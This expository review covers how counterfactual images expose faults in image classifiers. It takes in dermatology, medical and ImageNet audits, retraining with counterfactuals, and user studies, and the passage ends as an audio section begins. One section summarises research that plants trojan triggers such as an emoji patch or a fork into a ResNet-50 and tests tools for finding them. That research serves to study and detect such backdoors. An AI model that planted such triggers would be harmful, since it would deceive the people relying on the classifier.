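To confirm one of these findings, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a standard formula rather than a generator. Pinker images received more benign outputs from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as expected from the dermatologists' annotations. Different lighting or camera settings could have the same effect, so someone who photographed the same mole in two rooms might get two different answers.

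The test also shows why an attribute's frequency in the counterfactuals does not measure its importance. The dermatologists noted pinker skin most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs. But when the researchers altered the tint, DeepDerm's output changed most, falling by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeGrave and colleagues warn that an attribute's frequency depends on the classifier's sensitivity, but also on how many images the attribute is relevant to, what the generator tends to draw and what annotators notice. The dermatologists might never record a very slight change in a lesion's texture, even if it were enough to alter a prediction.

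The colour shift altered the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it confirms a sensitivity to the tint of the whole image. DeGrave and colleagues interpret the pinker skin in the same way. The shift left lightness unchanged, so it did not test the effect of darker skin. They could not test most of the other attributes because no reliable technique can, for example, remove an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else.

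They also used counterfactuals to examine individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists among the researchers said they would have ordered a biopsy. It misclassified another harmless lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Only the second mistake looks like a fault in what the classifier has learned.

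The counterfactual images suggested many features that these classifiers might use, and an intervention confirmed one of them. DeGrave and colleagues did not repair any of the classifiers.

### Isolating one attribute

The dermatologists often had to pick out several changes in one pair of pictures, and an obvious change, such as a darker lesion, can distract from a faint one. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) used StylEx, a method developed at Google that changes one attribute at a time.

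StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator has an internal list of numbers called the StyleSpace. Changing one of these numbers tends to change one visible property of the picture, such as the width of a vessel. An ordinary StyleGAN2 might not represent a subtle feature that matters to the classifier, so Lang and colleagues trained the generator to reproduce each original image while keeping the classifier's response the same. They also gave the generator the classifier's output for the original image.

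A program then raises and lowers each StyleSpace number by a fixed amount and records how the classifier's output changes. Suppose a chest X-ray scores 0.40 for "abnormal". Raising one number widens the heart and brings the score to 0.62, while raising another tilts the collarbones and brings it to 0.43. The program repeats this on many images and ranks the numbers by how often they change the output by more than 0.15. On this image, only the heart's width would count. The program discards numbers that push the output in opposite directions on different images.

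This makes the pictures easier to interpret, but it could miss features that work only in combination. If changing either of two numbers alone shifted the output by 0.05, but changing both shifted it by 0.30, neither number would pass the threshold. The method also does not guarantee that each number controls only one thing.

### Eight medical predictions

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to classifiers that made eight predictions from three kinds of image: photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. A panel including doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each attribute showed and why it might be associated with the condition. The table lists some attributes that raised the predicted probability. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would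 get 0.5 and a perfect classifier would get 1.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Attribute | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of eye | Cataract | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Front of eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounding by sex and age |
| Front of eye | High blood sugar | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
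| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | Wider veins | Known association |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.939 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormality | 0.969 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unknown |

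The cataract task was a positive control, since doctors already know which signs to look for. If StylEx had missed them, we would have little reason to trust its unexpected findings. The enlarged heart served the same purpose for chest X-rays. These successes suggest that StylEx can find conspicuous features, but they don't show how often it misses faint ones. Lang and colleagues also wanted classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, to make sure each had learned something relevant. The classifiers for smoking and high blood sugar reached only about 0.7, so the attributes StylEx found for them describe fairly weak classifiers.

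The eyeliner is the clearest sign of a fault. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Eyeliner also went with a higher predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel concluded that the classifier had probably picked up the indirect connection between eyeliner and low haemoglobin, and that this would have to be dealt with before anyone considered using the classifier.

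The abnormality classifier also gave higher scores to darker X-rays. (Lang and colleagues call these images over-exposed in one passage and under-exposed in another.) Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, and the exposure of those images varies more. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the circumstances in which staff took the X-ray.

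### Why the surprises remain hypotheses

The panel's explanations did not always fit the results. Collarbones that sat higher in the image lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. High collarbones are typical of portable X-rays, and Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel had expected the opposite effect. It then considered a curvature of the spine associated with low bone density, but that explanation also implied the opposite effect. The remaining suggestion was that this dataset contained relatively more White patients among its portable X-rays. That could be right, but the panel arrived at it after seeing the result, and Lang and colleagues call for further investigation.

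A thicker pale ring around the cornea lowered the classifier's predicted probability of high blood sugar. This was also surprising, because both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. The result probably came from the way the dataset was collected. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain may be healthier than average. The classifier may have learned a pattern that exists only in such programmes.

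Lang and colleagues call their findings hypotheses and say that the method was not designed to establish causes. StylEx gives fairly direct evidence that the classifier responds to eyeliner, because the output changed when the generator added it, although the generator may have changed something else around the eye. Photographing the same eyes with and without eyeliner would be a better test. No experiment on the classifier can explain why eyeliner is associated with low haemoglobin in these patients. The panel's explanation, which involves sex and age, is plausible, but testing it requires data about the patients.

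The experts also could not interpret some attributes, even when an animation made the change easy to see. A list of the attributes they could describe therefore probably overrepresents familiar medical signs and everyday objects.

In this study, the pictures suggested the features, and the measured changes in output partly confirmed them. Lang and colleagues proposed remedies, such as separate classifiers for portable and standard X-rays, but did not test whether these remedies would improve accuracy.

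### Sand, dry grass and water

StyleGAN works best on standardised pictures such as X-rays, and Lang and colleagues note that it can work less well when backgrounds and poses vary. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) used Stable Diffusion, a model that creates pictures from text, to search for faults in classifiers of everyday photographs. Its program adjusts Stable Diffusion's starting noise and text input until the picture has the desired effect on a classifier.

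In one experiment, Augustin and colleagues examined units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Other researchers had marked some of these units as spurious because they responded to the background rather than the object named by the class. Augustin and colleagues edited real photographs to raise or lower the activation of one such unit, using a mask to discourage changes to the animal. Raising a unit linked to "fiddler crab" added sand, and lowering it removed sand. For a unit linked to "prairie chicken", the same edits added or removed dry grass. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed a lot.

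This experiment shows that the background affects the classifier's confidence when the animal is present, but not whether the classifier can give the label without the animal. A second test showed that it can for another class, "great white shark". Neuhaus, Augustin and others had earlier found a combination of hidden features that seemed to make the classifier output this label. Augustin and colleagues altered pictures of a fireboat and an alligator to increase this combination. The surface of the water changed, the fireboat and alligator remained visible and no part of a shark appeared, but the classifier labelled both pictures "great white shark".

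They used heatmaps to check whether such units respond to the background. For four units marked as spurious, 77% to 86% of the heatmap's total lay outside the object. For four units that other researchers had linked to the object itself, the share was 31% to 50%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the role of the background, because the edits could change the background and not the object.

Editing the sand, grass and water changed the classifier's output while leaving the object almost unchanged, which is evidence that the classifier relies on these backgrounds. But Stable Diffusion made all the edits, and it may have added faint details along with the visible sand. Pasting a crab onto a plain background, or photographing an empty beach, would avoid that problem. Earlier work had already singled out the hidden features behind these faults, and the counterfactuals made it much easier to see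 what those features were.

### Checking a suspected fault on real photographs

Augustin and colleagues found other faults by generating images on which two classifiers disagreed. The classifiers were a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet and CLIP, which here classified images by comparing them with the names of the ImageNet classes. Their program started with a generated image of some class and changed it until CLIP gave that class high confidence and ConvNeXt did not.

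The results suggested that CLIP responds to individual words in a class name. It labelled waffles as "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", and a picture combining outer space with a bar as "space bar". To check these errors without the generator, Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, an enormous collection of web images, for real pictures that matched the descriptions. CLIP made the same mistakes on the pictures they show.

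Hand-picked examples can't establish how common such errors are, but one of these errors has been measured. CLIP labelled stone arch bridges "steel arch bridge", and it gave the same label to 14% of the ImageNet validation photographs of viaducts. This is good evidence of a fault in the classifier, since no generator had altered those photographs.

Augustin and colleagues then made counterfactuals for some of the misclassified viaducts, to see what would make CLIP classify them correctly. The counterfactuals mainly changed the shape of the arch, so CLIP may be separating the two classes by shape and not by material. The counterfactuals are the only evidence for this explanation, though not for the errors themselves.

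A counterfactual can also show that a classifier was not at fault. Augustin and colleagues generated counterfactuals for the errors of EVA02, a very accurate ImageNet classifier, and found that most of the errors involved photographs that contained several objects or had wrong labels. Retraining the classifier to agree with those labels would have made it worse.

DiG-IN can find only faults that show up in images Stable Diffusion can generate. When prompted for a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, Stable Diffusion generated a person. DiG-IN suggests faults and confirms some of them, but does not repair them.

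### Retraining on the altered images

The most developed attempt at repair comes from Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues that had nothing to do with the sums. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), turns misleading counterfactuals into training data:

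1. A program alters each training image until the classifier changes its answer, using the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) from the previous section.
2. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that ought to determine the class has changed.
3. If it has not, the altered picture keeps its original label and joins the training data.
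4. The program retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise blond hair from portraits in which almost every blond person is a woman. Asked to turn a blond woman into somebody "not blond", the program may produce a blond man. The classifier labels him "not blond", but the teacher sees that his hair is still blond. Adding the picture to the training set with the label "blond" supplies a kind of example that was rare there.

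Ordinary accuracy can hide this kind of fault, so Bender and colleagues divide the test images into four groups, by class and by whether the misleading feature is present, and average the four accuracies. In a dataset they assembled with industrial partners for testing whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats, the task is to tell early ovarian follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually bigger, so a classifier that used only size would be right about the 776 small early follicles and the 459 big growing ones, or 82% of the 1,507 images. But it would be wrong about every big early follicle and every small growing one, so its average group accuracy would be only 50%.

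The table gives average group accuracy before and after retraining, with the best of five other repair methods for comparison. For the first four datasets, the classifiers were trained on 1,000 images with a very strong false correlation (0.96).

| Data | Misleading feature | Before | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling portraits | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
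| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue samples | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on four datasets and second on the tissue samples. The improvement was much smaller for UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images. UNI improved from 70.6% to 75.2% when only a new final layer was trained, and from 67.9% to 70.6% when the whole model was trained further. UNI started out better, so there was less to repair, but these results are probably a better guide to what the owner of a large pretrained model could expect.

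The follicle study comes closest to completing all three steps on a practical problem. Bender and colleagues had already noticed the correlation with size during a preliminary analysis of the data, so they did not discover it through the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed that the classifier used it, because the program at first changed the follicle's size to change the classifier's answer. After retraining, the program changed the inner cells instead. Bender and colleagues did not report a test that altered size alone. The improved accuracy is indirect evidence that size had been a problem, but the retraining may have corrected other faults too, since on two of the artificial datasets it helped even when there was no planted correlation.

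### What the repair depended on

In most of these experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on extra data without the false correlation. Anyone with such data could train their classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods also had an advantage, because they received perfect labels for the misleading feature and CFKD did not. CFKD and the competing methods therefore both had information that a real auditor may lack.

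A person also served as the teacher, but only on the squares. The person, the oracle and a program given the part of each picture that mattered all improved the classifier. A teacher that accepted or rejected pictures at random reduced its accuracy to chance. Retraining on counterfactuals can therefore ruin a classifier if their labels are judged badly, and we don't yet know how well doctors would judge thousands of altered tissue images.

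The choice of generator mattered just as much. On the tissue samples, replacing SCE with ACE left the accuracy at 55.3%, and replacing it with DiME lowered it to 48.4%. But on the tagged portraits, ACE did almost as well as SCE (79.4% against 79.6%). In the earlier comparison, ACE had often failed to change the classifier's prediction on the squares and tissue samples, and the teacher cannot correct a misleading feature that the counterfactual does not expose.

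### Comparing ways to find and repair faults

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-implemented CFKD and four other repair methods and compared them under the same conditions. Each of the four tackles the misleading feature differently:

- Group DRO trains the classifier to do better on whichever group it handles worst.
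- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to the misleading feature and removes it from every image's representation.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction but retrains the classifier with a penalty for responding to it.

They used artificial and real datasets with few images and very strong false correlations, and made two versions of each, one with the misleading feature spread evenly across the classes and one with it spread unevenly. They found that the explanation-based methods (CFKD and the two ClArC methods) generally did better than the others, and that CFKD improved the classifiers most consistently. Both researchers helped develop CFKD, so the study is not an independent confirmation. Earlier benchmarks by other researchers had given mixed results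 for repair methods, and some found that ordinary training did as well or better. Those benchmarks did not include CFKD or RR-ClArC.

All the methods except CFKD need somebody to label which images contain the misleading feature. This is a serious obstacle if nobody knows what the feature is. Delzer and Bender therefore tested the methods both with correct labels and with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts heatmaps into clusters. Ideally, one cluster would contain the portraits that a classifier judged by the mouth, and another those it judged by a copyright tag. Delzer and Bender report that the technique worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. CFKD does not need these labels, but it does need a teacher who can tell whether the right feature has changed.

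They also found that validation images, which researchers use to choose settings and decide which version of a classifier to keep, become unreliable when the false correlation is very strong. If only four of 200 validation images go against the correlation, two in each class, then getting one more of those four right raises its group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over the four groups by 12.5, so a single image could easily lead a researcher to choose the wrong version. CFKD partly remedies this with a score called feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals made from the validation images that the teacher accepts as genuine changes of class. All 200 images contribute to this score, but it is only as reliable as the generator and the teacher.

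## Do people draw correct conclusions from these images?

The dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit listed many features that seemed to affect the classifiers, but the researchers could confirm only one of them. To test whether people draw correct conclusions from altered images, researchers need a classifier whose behaviour they know and viewers who don't know it. Such studies are rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations evaluated them with users, and most of those 36 used tabular data rather than images.

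### What the participants have to do

Studies of this kind give their participants different tasks, and a high score means something different in each.

| Task | Typical question | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the classes | Which species is this bird? | The images taught a real difference between the species |
| Predicting the model | What will the classifier answer for this new image? | The participant can anticipate the classifier, perhaps without knowing its reasons |
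| Finding a bias | Does the classifier use the animal's colour? | The participant knows what the classifier relies on |

An explanation can succeed at one task and fail at another. For the classifier that partly recognised fiddler crabs by the sand around them, a faithful counterfactual would add or remove sand. That would help someone find the bias but teach a student of crabs the wrong lesson. A generator that ignored the classifier and drew accurate claws would teach the student correctly but wouldn't reveal the bias. How well people can predict a classifier's answers is also a weak test of an explanation. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, a person who knows the animals can predict 95% of its answers without any explanation.

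Other studies collect people's opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals for tabular data on qualities such as how satisfying the explanation was. In one of the two user studies in *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025), participants judged the quality of image edits and how well each edit isolated a single feature. Such opinions affect whether people will use a method, but people can be satisfied with a false explanation.

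### Invented animals with planted biases

The most careful test of whether counterfactual images help people find a bias is *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022). In pilot studies, the researchers asked participants whether a model was fit for use, but participants approved models they knew to be biased. The researchers therefore asked directly which features the model used.

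Their program, Two4Two, draws two invented animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs sits inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy, and the legs' position is measured from 0 to 1. Every animal below 0.48 is a Peeky and every animal above 0.52 is a Stretchy. Between those values, an animal is equally likely to be either, whatever its leg position.

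Sixt and colleagues planted two biases, in colour and in block shape. In the ambiguous range, where the legs could not help the classifier, it could use colour because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Clear Peekies had mostly cubes and clear Stretchies had mostly round blocks, but block shape gave no information in the ambiguous range. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

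A classifier may not learn a planted bias. Two4Two can redraw a picture with only one attribute changed, so the researchers could measure how the classifier responded to each attribute.

| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
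| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit that a straight line can predict from the change in an attribute. Making the animal redder reliably moves the logit towards Stretchy, so colour has a high R². Making the background redder sometimes changes the answer too, but in no consistent direction, so its R² is low. Sixt and colleagues counted the legs, colour and block shape as relevant, and the background and posture as irrelevant. This is reasonable if "relevant" means that the classifier has learned a rule, but judged only by how often a change flips the answer, posture matters almost as much as block shape.

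### Counterfactuals from an invertible network

The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can run backwards. Run forwards, it turns a picture x into a list of features, z = φ(x), and computes a score from them:

f(x) = w · z + b

Run backwards, it turns any list of features into a picture, φ⁻¹(z). To change the score, a program moves the features along the weights w and inverts the result:

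x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

The score changes by α times w · w. Suppose there are two features, with z = (0.5, 0.3), w = (2, 1) and b = −0.3. The score is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, and w · w is 5. To bring the score to −1, α must be −0.4, which gives the features (−0.3, −0.1). The network then runs backwards to produce the image with those features.

Mirror-CFE, described earlier, also moves features in a straight line, but it needs a separately trained generator to produce the images. In this method the examined network generates them itself, so no second model can add grey hair or remove grain. But the method works only for invertible classifiers, and most classifiers in use are not invertible. Sixt and colleagues trained theirs partly to model the images as well as classify them, which keeps the inverted images realistic. The network had 261 million parameters and classified 96.7% of its test images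 correctly.

### Counterfactuals against a sorted grid

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online and gave each of them one of three displays, all with the same number of images:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 unaltered pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other.
- The counterfactual display used the same layout, but each row showed a single animal altered step by step to fit the five columns.
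- The concept display showed pictures with highlighted regions that matched patterns in one of the network's hidden layers.

Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and wrote a short reason. They earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. In an earlier study, only 49% of the 43 people analysed identified the colour bias from the grid, so there was room for a better explanation to raise that figure.

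The table shows the share of correct answers among the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept. Guessing would score 50%, and calling everything relevant would score 60%.

| Attribute | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted grid (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
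| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The averages for counterfactuals and the grid differed by 3.7 percentage points, or less than a fifth of one question per person, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The study therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals are better overall than the grid, which anyone can make from a classifier's outputs, although they may be modestly better.

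Excluding participants may also have slightly favoured the counterfactuals. Two annotators read the written answers and excluded 48 people for copying text or seriously misunderstanding the task. They removed 18 of the 80 who saw counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If the counterfactuals had confused some of those 18, excluding them made the counterfactuals look easier to use than they were.

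### Better on colour, worse on background

Counterfactuals helped most with colour, the bias that was hardest to find in the grid. A row of counterfactuals shows one animal turning from blue to red as the score changes, so the viewer doesn't have to detect a tendency among 50 different animals. Many participants expected a relevant feature to hold in every picture. One person who used the grid reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both kinds of animal included blue ones. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias.

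The counterfactuals led some people to a wrong conclusion about the background. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure each attribute in the altered pictures. From one end of a row to the other, the legs moved by an average of 0.66 on their 0-to-1 scale, while block shape changed by 0.62, animal colour by 0.44 and background colour by only 0.045. In their written reasons, 29 people said they saw no change in the background, while 21 saw one. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 thought the change was too slight to matter.

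These people had looked carefully. The background did change, and a counterfactual is supposed to change what matters to the classifier. Exact inversion of the network guarantees that the picture has the intended score, but not that every visible change contributed to it, so misleading changes can occur even without a separate generator. Viewers also couldn't tell which attributes mattered most from how much each one changed, because shape changed more than colour even though colour had more influence on the classifier.

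The differences for individual attributes are less certain than the overall comparison, because the researchers had not planned those tests in advance. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was below 0.001 for the legs and 0.033 for both colour and background.

A viewer who could change only the background would see how little it mattered. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested such a display with 24 people, who could swap an attribute of a bird and see the edited picture with the classifier's new prediction. The study was exploratory and used mock-up explanations, so it shows how people used the display but not whether they would understand a real classifier.

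### Teaching people to recognise birds

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known teaching experiment. Its method needs no generator because it copies from a real photograph. To explain why a classifier labelled a bird as species A and not species B, a program takes another photograph that the classifier labels B. It divides the features of both photographs into a 7 by 7 grid of cells and tries copying each cell of the B photograph over each cell of the A photograph. It keeps the copy that raises the probability of B the most, and repeats until the label changes. This took five to eight copies on average, depending on how similar the species were.

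In each session, participants studied nine training photographs to learn to tell two bird species apart, then identified the birds in five new photographs from memory. When they made a mistake in training, one group saw the regions the method had picked out in both birds, another saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong. The feedback highlighted regions of real photographs, so the experiment tested where the method directs attention, not whether people can interpret an altered picture.

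In a test with 26 graduate students in machine learning, accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactual regions, 74.3% with heatmaps and 71.1% without an explanation. The evidence for the advantage of counterfactual regions is weak. Researchers usually require a confidence level of 95%, but Goyal and colleagues report 87% for the difference from no explanation and 51% for the difference from heatmaps. In another test, with nine people who knew no machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with counterfactual regions and 61.7% without them.

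*SCOUT* (2020) repeated the experiment with a different method and stricter controls. Learners saw only the highlighted regions, so they couldn't pick up cues from elsewhere in the photograph. They reached 95% accuracy, compared with 60% when the regions were random and 77% when the whole photograph was visible. This suggests that the highlighted regions helped people more than the whole photograph did.

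In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) used altered images to teach people to tell classes apart. Their method represents each image as a list of numbers, averages the lists for each class, and shifts an image's list by the difference between the averages. A diffusion model then redraws the image from the shifted list, for example turning a monarch butterfly into a viceroy by adding a black line across the wing. People who trained with these images told the classes apart significantly better than people who trained with unrelated examples of each class.

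The experiment suggests that seeing the same butterfly as two species makes the difference between them easier to learn. It doesn't test whether people can understand a classifier, because no classifier directs these edits. The method may also reveal differences that experts haven't described. In simulated images of black holes, it changed the brightness of a ring and the evenness of the wisps around it. Chiquier and colleagues say specialists had not identified these as distinguishing features.

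### What people draw when asked for a counterfactual

Delaney and colleagues had people make the counterfactuals, which computer methods usually generate. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread, such as a 5 that it had labelled 3. The students used a digital pen and eraser to change each digit so that the network would label it correctly. Half the students were told to make the smallest change possible. Four computer methods then altered the same digits.

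The students, even those who had tried to make the smallest change, changed the digits much more than three of the four methods did, including the method of Wachter and colleagues. The fourth method, REVISE, made changes about as large as the students' by the L2 norm and larger by the L1 norm. In a pilot study with 30 doodles and five participants, people who saw a helicopter that the network had labelled "mushroom" added rotor blades, while the methods made small changes to pixels or failed to find an answer.

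The researchers also tested how reliably the network assigned the altered images to the new class. They ran it many times with some of its units switched off at random and averaged the probability of that class. For digits, the average was 0.94 for the human versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the four methods. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make meaningful changes that bring a picture close to a typical member of the new class. Most of their measures support this, but on a measure of how well a picture fits in among real images, where higher is better, REVISE scored 0.32 and people 0.06.

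To compare people with each method, the researchers averaged all the human versions of a digit into one picture. Averaging cannot make the typical human change look larger than it was, so the finding about size still holds. The other scores were calculated from the averaged picture, which no participant drew.

The study measures how people think a digit should look. The students were trying to repair a picture without knowing which features the network used. A counterfactual that resembles their repairs will probably be easy to read, but it may not show the reason for the mistake. If a network misread a 5 because of a stray dot, removing the dot would be the most informative change, but a person might redraw the whole upper stroke. Delaney and colleagues did not test whether either kind of picture helped anyone understand the network.

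### Finding planted triggers

In all these experiments, viewers started from particular images. An auditor may instead have to find a fault that no available image reveals. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this by planting 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trojan makes the network give a wrong label when a trigger is present. The triggers were of three kinds, with four of each:

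- A patch, such as a smiley emoji, that the researchers paste into a photograph. The emoji made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- A visual style applied to the whole photograph, such as the pattern of a jaguar's coat.
- An ordinary object in the scene. Photographs that contained a fork received the label "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

Nine methods then generated pictures that pushed the network towards each wrong label, without access to images containing the trigger. Most of these pictures are more like adversarial inputs than counterfactuals, because they don't have to stay close to an original photograph. For each trigger, people saw ten pictures from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another group saw the pictures from all nine.

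| Method | How it makes a picture | How well people did |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a small pattern that causes the wrong label | Among the worst |
| Fourier feature visualisation (two versions) | Builds an image from wave patterns to excite an output or hidden units | Among the worst |
| CPPN feature visualisation, hidden units | Uses a small network to draw an image that excites hidden units | Worse than the version for the output |
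| CPPN feature visualisation, output | Does the same for the output of the wrong class | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | Optimises the pixels of a patch to work on many photographs | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Adjust an image generator until its patches cause the wrong label | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Finds real photographs that affect the network as the generated patches do | Among the best |
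| All nine together | – | Highest average, but not significantly |

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the best single method, people identified the triggers 49% of the time, almost four times the rate for guessing. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

The multiple-choice format makes the task easier than a real audit, where nobody supplies a list that contains the answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong effect on a network, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. They also note that people may recognise a fork in a generated picture when the network is responding to a hidden pattern instead. SNAFUE uses real photographs to reduce this risk, although these can contain hidden patterns too.

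In the 2024 competition, a modified version of one of the generator methods set a new record on the same test, but the style triggers were still hard to identify. The competition also challenged researchers to find four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any method. Two of the five teams named all four. One generated pictures, while the other used lists of words ranked by their effect on the network, so a picture isn't always necessary to identify a trigger. Both teams compared the network with a version that had no planted triggers. An auditor who suspects that a classifier has learned a fault from its training data will rarely have such a version.

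### The comparison a study needs

The same explanation can seem very helpful or barely helpful, depending on what the other participants saw. The table gives the share of correct answers in three of the experiments.

| Study | Explanation being tested | Easier comparison | Harder comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | Counterfactual regions, 95% | Random regions, 60% | Whole photograph, 77% |
| Sixt and colleagues | Counterfactual images, 84.5% | Concepts, 32.2% | Sorted grid, 80.8% |
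| Goyal and colleagues | Counterfactual regions, 78.8% | No explanation, 71.1% | Heatmap, 74.3% |

In the study by Sixt and colleagues, people who saw counterfactuals did 52 points better than people who saw concepts, but most of that advantage arose because the concepts misled people into doing worse than guessing. Comparing counterfactuals only with concepts would therefore have exaggerated how much counterfactuals help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar effect in an experiment where 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's answers. People who saw a heatmap that marked eye-catching parts of the image, and had nothing to do with the classifier, predicted less accurately than people who saw no explanation.

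To show that altered images help people understand a classifier, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same number of unaltered images with the classifier's outputs, arranged to make patterns easy to spot. An auditor would have these images anyway, because they take almost no effort to produce. A group that sees no images, or only a label, is too weak a comparison.

Even if people did clearly better with counterfactuals than with the sorted grid, that would not show that the benefit came from the classifier. They might learn more from any matched pairs of pictures, as they apparently did with the butterflies. To test this, another group could see counterfactuals made with the same generator for a different classifier, such as the untrained network that Väth and colleagues used. If that group identified the biases equally well, people would be learning about the data from the pictures,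 not about the model. SCOUT's random regions are a partial version of this control, since they keep the format of the explanation and remove its content.

The questions must also include features that the classifier ignores. If the Two4Two study had not asked about background and posture, a participant who called every attribute relevant would have scored 100%, and nobody would have noticed the harm done by the slight change in background. The groups must also be large enough. Delaney and colleagues point to an experiment that appears to have divided 20 experts among ten conditions, with two people in each.

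The grid was better for the background and the counterfactuals were better for colour, so an auditor might do best with both. Sixt and colleagues gave each participant only one display, so they did not test the combination.

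## How is a changed sound presented, and what can a listener learn from it?

The experiments described so far used pictures, but a program can also alter a recording until a classifier gives it a different label or a speech recogniser transcribes different words. Anyone can listen to the result, but comparing two recordings is harder than comparing two pictures because the listener has to remember one while the other plays. Another difficulty is that many audio models work from a picture of the sound, and converting an altered picture back into sound introduces further changes.

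### Waveforms, spectrograms and phase

A microphone records sound as a waveform, a line that rises and falls with air pressure. A computer stores the height of that line many times a second, at a rate called the sampling rate. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used speech sampled 16,000 times a second, with each value stored as a 16-bit whole number. Five seconds of such speech is a list of 80,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values. The perturbation δ is another list of the same length. Researchers often rescale the values to run from −1 to 1, as the examples below do.

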